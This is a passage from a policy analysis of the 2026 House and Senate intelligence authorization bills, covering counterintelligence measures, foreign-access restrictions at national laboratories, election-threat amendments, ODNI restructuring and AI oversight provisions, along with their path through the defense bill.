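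The committee's plans for this year still rely on the NCSC, so Congress evidently did not create the center. When the House passed the final act in December 2025, Crawford highlighted its powers to protect intelligence sites from drones (House Intelligence Committee, 2025).

### This year's smaller measures

The committee fairly describes its new counterintelligence measures as "iterative progress". They would improve training and resources for counterintelligence staff, have the agencies check whether existing programs work, and strengthen the agencies' ability to find and disrupt foreign spies. The public descriptions include no measure that would let one official command the rest.

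Training is the least contentious and most familiar of these measures. The committee's bill for fiscal year 2025, as reported to Congress, already had a section on formal counterintelligence training for Energy Department staff. Checking whether programs work could be more useful than training if outsiders do it, because an agency that reviews its own program will usually find a reason to keep it.

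Ronny Jackson, a Texas Republican on the committee, won an amendment requiring the IC's inspector general, who is outside the CIA, to audit how the agency's counterintelligence and security offices investigate its own staff, according to his office's *Rep. Ronny Jackson Advances Key National Security Provisions*. The David Rush case makes this an obvious subject for an audit.

The bill would also require the FBI to account separately for its spending on counterterrorism and counterintelligence. At present, a field office might move agents from watching Chinese intelligence officers to a terrorism case, and Congress might not notice for months. The FBI has moved many staff recently, and figures that Senator Warner released in October 2025 showed nearly a quarter of its agents working on immigration enforcement. Separate accounts wouldn't stop such moves, but they would make it easier for the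 committee to ask whether agents were still working on counterintelligence.

The accounts could also be misleading, because some spending serves more than one mission. An informant in an Iranian network might report on both a planned attack and an Iranian spy, and the FBI would have to decide whether to count the cost as counterterrorism or counterintelligence. If it could reclassify such costs at will, the totals would be a poor measure of spending on each mission.

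### National laboratories

The bill's harshest restriction on foreign ties applies to the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories. They would get no National Intelligence Program money unless they denied entry to anyone from a country of concern, such as China, Russia or Iran.

The security case is fairly strong. Some laboratories design nuclear weapons, and several run the world's fastest supercomputers. China's 2017 intelligence law requires its citizens to help with state intelligence work, so even a scientist with no wish to spy might face pressure, particularly one with parents in China. Strider Technologies, a company that sells research on such risks, reported in 2022 that at least 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos had returned to China since 1987 to do research. Some worked on hypersonic missiles and warheads.

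Most of those scientists probably broke no law. They learned useful things in America and then took another job, which is harder to prevent than theft. A ban on entry would at least prevent this among people who would otherwise have come.

Tom Cotton, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, said in 2025 that about 40,000 foreign citizens, including more than 8,000 from China and Russia, had received access to the laboratories' sites, information or technology in fiscal year 2023. Some may have had only remote access, so the number who would lose entry may be somewhat lower.

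A December 2024 law already bars citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the nonpublic areas of the nuclear weapons laboratories, with some exceptions. The House bill would therefore matter most at laboratories that do mainly open science, such as Argonne and Fermilab, where scientists intend to publish most of their results anyway.

AI research could suffer badly. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked authors at a leading AI conference in 2022, found that 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. The figures cover companies and universities as well as laboratories, and many of the researchers from China have since become Americans or permanent residents, so they don't show how many AI researchers the laboratories would lose. But they suggest that an employer who refuses Chinese applicants gives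 up a large part of the best talent. The timing is also awkward, because in November 2025 President Trump ordered the Energy Department to build a national AI platform for science, the Genesis Mission, on the laboratories' computers and data.

Some of the people turned away would do their research in China instead. In 1950 the United States accused Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, of being a communist. Five years later it let Qian leave for China, where he built up the country's missile program.

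The ban's effect depends largely on who counts as a person "from" a country of concern. If it covers only citizens of those countries who live outside America, the laboratories would mainly lose visitors. If it also covers American permanent residents, the laboratories would have to shut out staff who have lived in America for decades. If it covered everyone born in China, it would exclude American citizens, which would be wrong and very probably illegal.

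The ban also relies on withholding intelligence money, which could produce odd results. A laboratory that does a lot of intelligence work would have to comply, but it probably has strict rules already. A laboratory with one small intelligence contract and hundreds of Chinese researchers might sensibly give up the contract, so the intelligence agencies would lose its help and the researchers would stay. The Energy Department's intelligence office, which looks for spies at the laboratories, is also part of the intelligence community. Unless the bill exempts that office's work, the cutoff could remove counterintelligence staff from the laboratories that need them most.

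A ban on entry also might not stop someone from using a laboratory's supercomputer over the internet. This is a serious gap for AI, because a thief can steal a model's weights without visiting the building.

A narrower rule would probably give better security with less damage. Laboratories could keep foreign researchers away from sensitive projects, check individuals with ties to foreign militaries, and watch for unusual downloads. The committee's fiscal year 2025 bill set requirements for foreign nationals' access, but the committee hasn't explained publicly why it now wants to exclude everyone from these countries.

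### Universities with Chinese ties

Intelligence agencies would also have to stop funding universities with ties to certain Chinese entities. The bill specifies these entities, but the committee's public list does not. The ban might cover universities that work closely with China's military, technology companies or Communist Party bodies.

Experience suggests that universities respond to this kind of pressure. Most universities that hosted Confucius Institutes, which are language and culture centers backed by the Chinese government, closed them after Congress threatened the universities' defense funding. The Government Accountability Office counted about 100 institutes in 2019 and fewer than five by 2023.

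A large university could close a language center more easily than it could end every foreign tie it might have. A machine learning professor may have written a paper with someone at a listed university, or the medical school may run an exchange with one. Counting a single joint paper as a tie could cost the agencies access to many of the best computer science departments, but counting only formal contracts could let a professor keep sharing ideas privately with a military laboratory. A sensible rule would name the kinds of tie it covers and give a university time to end them before it loses funding.

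Counterintelligence efforts can also frighten researchers. From 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage that brought several failed cases against professors. A 2023 study by Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 American academics of Chinese descent and found that 42% were afraid to conduct research. That is a very large share, even if people who felt strongly were more likely to answer.

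### Former officials and their clients

Ronny Jackson also wrote the ten-year restriction on former officials. The committee says only that it covers "certain" former officials, but Jackson's office says these are people whose jobs required Senate confirmation, a small group that includes the DNI and the CIA director. For ten years, they could not lobby for companies controlled by a foreign adversary or represent them before the US government. Jackson lists the adversaries as China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

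This seems reasonable, because a former CIA director knows what the government fears about a Chinese drone company and whom to call about it. Former officials can find other clients, and an American who wants to defend a Chinese company can still do so in public.

But the ban would cover only top officials, and federal law already bars many former intelligence employees from doing national security work for hostile governments. The new rule would mainly extend the restrictions to ordinary lobbying, such as lobbying on trade or data rules. A career officer who had spent 25 years working on China could still take the same client if no other law applied.

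The committee and Jackson also describe the clients differently. Jackson refers to entities that an adversary "controlled", while the committee refers to entities "linked" to one. A company in which a Chinese state fund owns 5% of the shares might be linked to China without China controlling it. Former officials would need to know which word is in the bill, because the provision would apply to them for ten years.

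### A public list of United Front groups

The United Front Work Department is a Chinese Communist Party body that tries to win over or neutralize people outside the party, including Chinese communities overseas. The bill would require the agencies to compile a list of entities associated with the department, with classified and unclassified versions.

A public list could help a mayor who is invited by a friendship association and cannot check who funds it. It could also help Chinese Americans, who are often the first targets. In 2024 a man in New York pleaded guilty to acting as an illegal agent of the Chinese government by helping to run a secret police station in Manhattan's Chinatown.

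However, "associated with" is so broad that it could cover a community group that sent its president to one banquet in Beijing, or accepted money for a New Year parade from a donor with party connections. If American intelligence agencies listed such a group, it could lose members, donations and its bank account even if it had done nothing illegal. The government could refuse to explain the listing because the evidence was secret.

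The list would be fairer if it described each group's connection and if groups could ask an independent reviewer to correct mistakes. Naming a group could also reveal to Beijing that the agencies have a source inside it, so they may well leave the most interesting names off the public version.

### Warnings for states and cities

Foreign spies may also target mayors and state officials. The bill would expand the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's relationship with state, local, tribal and territorial governments and its role in sharing threat information. It would also have officials look at shortfalls in "reportable" counterintelligence information, which could mean suspicious contacts that people should report but don't.

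The idea has support elsewhere in Congress. In May 2026 a House panel approved a Democratic proposal to have the Department of Homeland Security give more help to state and local officials who face foreign espionage, according to Nextgov's *House panel approves slate of DHS intelligence reform bills* (2026). If both measures passed, local officials might have two federal offices to contact, in addition to the local FBI office.

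The bill's cyber measures include the one-state trial of monthly unclassified briefings and would require the DNI's office to write a strategy for sharing information with states and localities, CyberScoop reports. The GAO would examine what agencies share now, how they avoid interfering with each other's work, and how much security clearances hinder sharing.

Clearances make threat information harder to share. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center* describes monthly secret-level briefings for critical infrastructure operators, which can include more detail than unclassified ones. But the person who runs a small town's network probably has no clearance and couldn't act openly on what they heard. An unclassified warning that names a flaw in the town's software would be more useful than a secret one about who is exploiting it.

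A trial in one state is a small response to the problem, though. In September 2025, the federal government stopped funding the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which warned thousands of state and local bodies about cyber threats. A month is also a long time in cybersecurity, because attackers can start using a newly published flaw within hours. Briefings could help a state plan its defenses but would do little to stop an attack already under way. The results from one state also may not apply well to others, since a large state with its own cyber command needs different help from a small one.

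Clayton told senators in July that sharing cyber threat information would be a priority. Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, had talked about similar trials, but little resulted. Clayton has run both offices since November and could probably start a trial without waiting for the bill.

The House bill would also have the Energy Department's intelligence office assess foreign cyber threats to critical energy infrastructure, including what the attackers intend.

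### Foreign threats to elections

Four days before the markup, President Trump was preparing to give a televised speech about the 2020 election, in which he reportedly intended to reveal foreign plans to interfere. Democrats on the committee wrote to the heads of four intelligence agencies that day, asking them not to let anyone use intelligence to support false claims, according to *Bera, House Intelligence Committee Democrats Call on Intelligence Community Leadership to Rebut*, from Ami Bera's office.

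The letter drew on a 2021 assessment in which the agencies reported no indications that any foreign actor had tried to alter any technical aspect of voting in 2020. *House Intelligence Democrats Call on Intelligence Leadership to Rebut Trump’s Election Lies*, from Chrissy Houlahan's office, also quotes the Democrats as saying that the agencies were "not complying" with their legal duties to protect upcoming elections. The Democrats wanted any new disclosure to undergo the agencies' normal analytic checks and go to the intelligence committees first.

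At the markup, the committee adopted three Democratic amendments on elections. Himes's amendment would require the agencies to publish an unclassified assessment of foreign intelligence threats to the 2026 midterms. One from Jason Crow of Colorado would withhold part of ODNI's funding until Congress received overdue reports on the 2024 and 2026 elections. The third, from Chrissy Houlahan of Pennsylvania, would protect analysts from retribution by agency leaders for working on foreign influence in American elections.

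The session was closed, so the public does not know whether Republicans supported these amendments or merely let them through. The committee's list of the bill's measures omits all three.

There are good reasons to want these assessments. In 2025 the Trump administration disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and announced deep cuts to the DNI's center on foreign influence, whose work included elections. The administration argued that such offices had been used to censor Americans. This concern has some basis, because officials had discussed Americans' posts with social media companies. But agencies can assess what Russia or Iran is doing without having any posts removed.

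Himes's amendment came too late for its main purpose, which was to make the agencies warn voters before the November 3 election, because the bill had not become law by then. The agencies were free to publish an assessment anyway, as they had in a series of updates before the 2024 election, but it is unconfirmed whether they did. Under a 2018 executive order, the DNI should also report on foreign interference within 45 days of a federal election, in this case by December 18, but that report goes to the President and other senior officials and need not be public. An assessment published in 2027 could still help states prepare for the 2028 election.

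Crow's amendment has a better chance of changing what officials do because it takes away money. The committee tried the same method last year over the late open-source plan, but Congress dropped it. The public accounts don't give the size of the cut, and a large one could fall on the people who write the missing reports.

Houlahan's amendment responds to a plausible fear that analysts will be punished for unwelcome findings. In May 2025 Gabbard removed the two leaders of the National Intelligence Council after it produced an assessment that undercut the administration's claims about a Venezuelan gang. Gabbard's office accused them of politicizing intelligence. Existing law protects intelligence employees who report wrongdoing, but writing an unwelcome assessment isn't reporting wrongdoing. The amendment could fill that gap. Retaliation would still be hard to prove, because a manager can say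 that an analyst was reassigned for ordinary reasons.

### The 2020 election in Fulton County

The committee rejected an amendment from Krishnamoorthi that would have barred the FBI from using National Intelligence Program money to investigate the 2020 election in Fulton County, Georgia. FBI agents had searched the county's election center in January 2026 and seized ballots and other records from 2020.

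Krishnamoorthi argued that the FBI's intelligence staff should concentrate on foreign intelligence, terrorism, cyberattacks and other real threats, according to his office. The majority has not published its reasons for voting the amendment down. A Republican could have argued that Congress should not use a budget bill to interfere in a particular investigation, or that spending intelligence money on the investigation is appropriate if investigators suspect a foreign government was involved.

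The first argument is somewhat persuasive, since politicians who could stop an investigation they disliked might protect their friends. The second argument depends on evidence that nobody has made public. The Democrats wrote in their letter that the committee had repeatedly asked for updates to the 2021 finding and had received nothing that contradicted it.

The amendment would have had a limited effect, because the FBI could have continued the investigation with its ordinary law enforcement money. Krishnamoorthi did not say in his statement how much intelligence money, if any, was spent in Fulton County. The bill's new accounting rules for the FBI might eventually show whether agents had charged such work to counterintelligence, but only if the FBI reported its spending in enough detail.

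## How the Senate bill differs, and whether either can become law

The House and Senate intelligence committees must agree on a common text before H.R. 9624 can become law. The Senate committee approved its own bill, S. 4615, by 14 votes to 3 on May 20, 2026. All nine Republicans voted for it, along with four Democrats and Angus King of Maine, an independent who usually sides with them. Democrats Ron Wyden, Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and Jon Ossoff of Georgia voted against it.

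Wyden and Heinrich explained their votes in the Senate Intelligence Committee's August 5 report, which includes members' separate views. They objected that the majority had prevented debate on certain classified activities supported by the classified annex, and they were also worried about the activities themselves. Wyden, who has served on the committee for more than 25 years, could not recall it ever refusing to consider an amendment to the annex before. Ossoff did not explain his vote in the report.

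Wyden also objected to the public part of the bill. According to him, S. 4615 would end Senate confirmation for four posts: the general counsels of the CIA and ODNI, who advise on whether secret activities are legal, and the directors of the National Counterterrorism Center and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center. Republicans defeated two of his amendments by 9 votes to 8. One would have restored whistleblower protections from earlier committee bills. The other would have barred intelligence contractors from selling the location data of intelligence officers, which a foreign service could use to find out where they live.

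None of the published objections is about AI, so the bill's AI sections are unlikely to be what stops it in the Senate.

### A smaller office for the DNI

The two committees differ most clearly over ODNI. The House bill would establish a chief AI officer there by law, while the Senate bill would mostly shrink the office. It would abolish the position of IC chief data officer and two councils, including one through which cabinet secretaries advise the DNI on the intelligence budget. Under the text published by Congress, the DNI would also have 90 days to close a foreign languages program and the Intelligence Community Innovation Unit, which Congress created to help the agencies adopt commercial technology. The National Intelligence University would move to the Defense Department's National Defense University.

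The Senate committee's report lists most of these cuts without defending them. Tom Cotton, the committee's chairman, argued for shrinking the office in 2025, when he proposed to limit ODNI to 650 staff. He said Congress had meant the office to be small, but it had become a large bureaucracy. Tulsi Gabbard, then the DNI, announced her own plan that August to cut the staff by more than 40%. Some of the Senate bill would therefore confirm what the office was already doing. For example, the committee says it supports the DNI's decision to move the university, although it still has "many unanswered questions" about who will pay for what.

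Cotton and four other Republicans give a second reason in their additional views. They say intelligence agencies drifted into domestic matters under President Biden, and cite the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office, which in 2021 began analyzing domestic terrorism with no foreign connection. S. 4615 would limit the legal definition of intelligence to foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, and restrict domestic work at that office and at the National Counterterrorism Center. Wyden also fears the counterterrorism center's domestic work, but blames the Trump administration for expanding it.

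Section 308 states that the DNI has no police, subpoena or law enforcement powers and no internal security functions. The law has long placed the same limits on the CIA's director. The DNI has no such powers now, so the section would mainly stop a future DNI from claiming them. The committee does not explain the provision, but one plausible reason is that Gabbard went to Fulton County, Georgia, in January 2026 while FBI agents were searching its election center.

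The House committee justifies adding to ODNI by arguing that 18 agencies are adopting AI separately and need someone to coordinate them. The argument is fair, but data sharing needs coordination too. An AI model can't find a pattern across two agencies' files if the agencies won't share them, and the Senate bill would abolish the official whose job is to help them do so.

The House and Senate positions look fairly easy to reconcile. Congress could create the AI post in law, abolish the data post and give the AI officer both sets of duties. Allison Curran is already the IC's chief AI officer, so the House provision need not add any staff. The Senate bill assigns tasks to the same officer, which suggests that the post is meant to continue. The bill also keeps Curran's other job, as head of policy and capabilities, though with the lesser title of assistant director.

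The public amounts for the DNI's Management Account are also close, at $568 million in the Senate bill and $591 million in the House bill as introduced. Both are well below last year's figure.

Section 308 does not clearly conflict with the House plan to give the IC's inspector general law enforcement powers. The inspector general works within ODNI but is a separate officer under the law, and the section limits only the DNI. Negotiators could add a sentence to make this clear.

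They may have more trouble with a less obvious conflict over the House bill's ten-year restriction on working for foreign adversaries. According to Ronny Jackson's office, the restriction covers former officials whose jobs required Senate confirmation. If the Senate bill ended confirmation for the head of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, people who later held that post might escape the restriction. Exempting them would make little sense, because the head of the center writes the country's strategy against foreign spies. Congress could avoid this by listing the covered posts in the House provision.

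Foreign policy could cause more disagreement than ODNI's organization. S. 4615 would require intelligence support for Ukraine for as long as its war with Russia lasts, and the DNI would have to tell Congress about any decision to materially reduce that support. Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, praised the section for ensuring that the support continues. A president who wanted to use the support as leverage in negotiations might oppose the section for the same reason. The bill would also limit cuts in intelligence sharing with Israel.

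### How last year's act became law

The two committees rarely try to pass their bills separately, because Senate debating time is scarce and few members can discuss secret programs in public. They usually attach an agreed text to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defense policy law that Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. The intelligence act for fiscal year 2026 became Division F of the NDAA that the President signed on December 18, 2025.

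This can happen quickly. The House committee filed its report on H.R. 5167, its bill for that year, only 20 days before the President signed the final law. In October 2026 a legislative tracking site still listed H.R. 9624 as only ordered to be reported, but that is weak evidence that the bill has failed, because its provisions could become law without the House ever voting on H.R. 9624 itself.

By taking this route, the House committee lost its open-source reforms and its proposed National Counterintelligence Center, neither of which made it into the final act. When a few senior members negotiate in private and then attach the result to a huge defense bill, other members get one vote on the whole thing. To protest the loss of the open-source reforms, a member would have had to vote against a pay raise for soldiers.

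The chief AI officer has better prospects than those measures did, because the post costs little, already exists and appears in the Senate's own bill. The inspector general's new powers also have an important supporter in Senator Chuck Grassley. The House measures that would give agencies a lot of work, or take authority from one, are probably at more risk.

### This year's defense bill

The NDAA has been much more contentious this year, mainly because of the war with Iran, which the United States and Israel attacked on February 28, 2026. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* describes how Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's NDAA over the administration's handling of the war. They did so on July 14, six days before the House committee approved H.R. 9624.

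The House passed its version, H.R. 8800, by 216 votes to 212 on July 22. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that Democrats overwhelmingly opposed it because of the war. Before sending the bill to the Senate, the House also agreed to attach the SAVE America Act, which would impose stricter voter identification rules. President Trump had said he would sign no other legislation until Congress sent him the voting bill, but Senate Republican leaders said they lacked the votes to pass it.

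The two chambers still had different texts in mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the version the House had passed with one from the Senate Armed Services Committee. Democrats then won control of the House in the November 3 elections. Republicans had only weeks left to pass their defense priorities before losing their majority, according to *The GOP's national security lame-duck priorities* (Brest, 2026).

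By early December, Senate leaders were trying to combine the NDAA and a stopgap spending bill in one large package. On December 3, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took the first procedural step on a shell bill, an empty bill that the Senate can fill with a negotiated text. Thune said the NDAA "has come together" well enough to pass if another bill carried it (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). Using a shell bill would probably also let the Senate avoid the House text, which has the voting bill attached.

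House Republican leaders wanted to pass a stopgap by itself first and perhaps take up the NDAA a week later, according to a Politico report of December 7 quoted in Political Wire's *Thune Eyes ‘Megadeal’ as Shutdown Looms* (2026). The House Freedom Caucus, a group of very conservative Republicans, called the Senate package "a mess". According to Rosenberg's *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* (2026), the talks also depended on a deal to stop funding offensive military action against Iran while paying to replace the munitions the Pentagon had used. The President would have to accept that limit on military action.

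On December 7, senators were close to releasing the compromise text but had not yet done so. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources*, a page of official documents, listed only the House's own versions, so it was unclear whether the compromise had an intelligence division or which AI provisions it might contain. Rosenberg's list of bills that might join the package includes a farm bill, health care changes and the renewal of a warrantless surveillance authority that expired in June, but not an intelligence authorization act. This is weak evidence that the negotiators had left the act out, because last year's was part of the NDAA and a reporter would not necessarily list it separately.

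An agreed intelligence act could pass as part of the Senate's package. It could also pass under the House leaders' approach, but only if they then held a separate vote on the NDAA, which they had described only as a possibility. The main danger is delay, because any bill not passed before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire. The committees could reuse their texts next year, but Democrats will control the House, and Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker, would choose the House committee's new chair. Democrats would probably keep the chief AI officer and might add stronger oversight, including of intelligence on elections. Raja Krishnamoorthi, who wrote the House bill's AI oversight measure, would not be in the House to defend it, because he ran for the Senate this year instead of seeking reelection.

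### The money

Appropriations are further behind. The Senate began work on a stopgap spending bill on August 3, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan stopgap spending bill inches forward in Senate* (2026). As of early December, government funding was due to run out on December 11. The Senate's year-end package would extend funding into early 2027.

Stopgap laws generally hold agencies to about the previous year's rate of spending and bar the Pentagon from starting new programs. An intelligence agency could keep paying for an AI model it already used, but it might have to wait to start a large new contract. Even if the House committee's increase for frontier models became law in December, the agencies might not get the extra money for months.

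The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft defense spending bill, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), would supply most of the intelligence money. A summary from the committee's Republican majority, *Defense, 2027*, puts the total at nearly $1.1 trillion for the Defense Department and the intelligence community together, and highlights munitions, missile defense and aircraft. The total is only about $25 million below the President's request for the same activities, but the committee moved money around within it, so outsiders could not see even a large increase or cut for the intelligence agencies.

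The final total may also be lower. Chris Coons of Delaware, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defense spending panel, expects it to be closer to $1 trillion, Beinart (2026) reported in *Coons* on November 23. *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* (McDougall, 2026) reports that the Democrat likely to lead the House Armed Services Committee next year has talked about a cap at that level. If appropriators must cut about $70 billion, new AI projects could be easier to cut than half-built satellites. But both parties favor spending on AI, and the sums may be small by Pentagon standards.

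### What the agencies can do without the bill

The intelligence agencies could keep working if Congress passed no intelligence authorization act. Federal law normally requires Congress to authorize intelligence spending specifically, but defense spending laws have usually treated the money they provide as authorized until the yearly act passes. Stopgap spending laws have usually waived the requirement. Congress enacted no intelligence authorization act for fiscal years 2006 through 2009, and the agencies continued to operate.

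They could also adopt much of the AI policy in both bills voluntarily. Curran could keep serving as chief AI officer. The NSA could give its AI Security Center more staff from its existing budget, and the DNI could order agencies to label AI-generated intelligence used in targeting. In its report, the Senate committee tells the National Counterintelligence and Security Center and the FBI to offer AI companies and researchers briefings on foreign threats. In return, the companies could volunteer information about attempts to sabotage their models or copy the models' abilities without permission. None of this requires a new statute, but officials with other priorities could put it off.

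Other measures do need legislation. The inspector general's agents cannot give themselves the power to make arrests, and an agency cannot impose a ten-year ban on lobbying by its former director. The Senate's temporary ban on outside departments using the IC's information in AI agents would be much weaker if it were only a policy, because the DNI could lift it at any time.

DNI Jay Clayton already has another way to influence AI policy through the White House's AI task force, which he has led since October. The administration calls it the Super Intelligence Force. On December 3 the White House said that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). These commitments are voluntary, but they place more demands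 on AI companies than the measures described in the House committee's public summary of H.R. 9624.

Clayton's two roles could be complementary. He can learn about a model's weaknesses from the companies and warn the agencies that use it, and a company that wants intelligence contracts has reason to cooperate. But he may be reluctant to press a company when the agencies he coordinates depend on its model. Section 308 of the Senate bill would not prevent him from leading the task force, but it would confirm that he cannot subpoena a company's records as DNI.

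The task force is a poor substitute for Mark Kelly's measures in the Senate bill. The December commitments cover how companies manage their own safety, whereas Kelly wants Congress to know when an agency uses a model to help choose a target. Clayton could require the agencies to report such uses to him without a new law, but he would decide how much to tell Congress.
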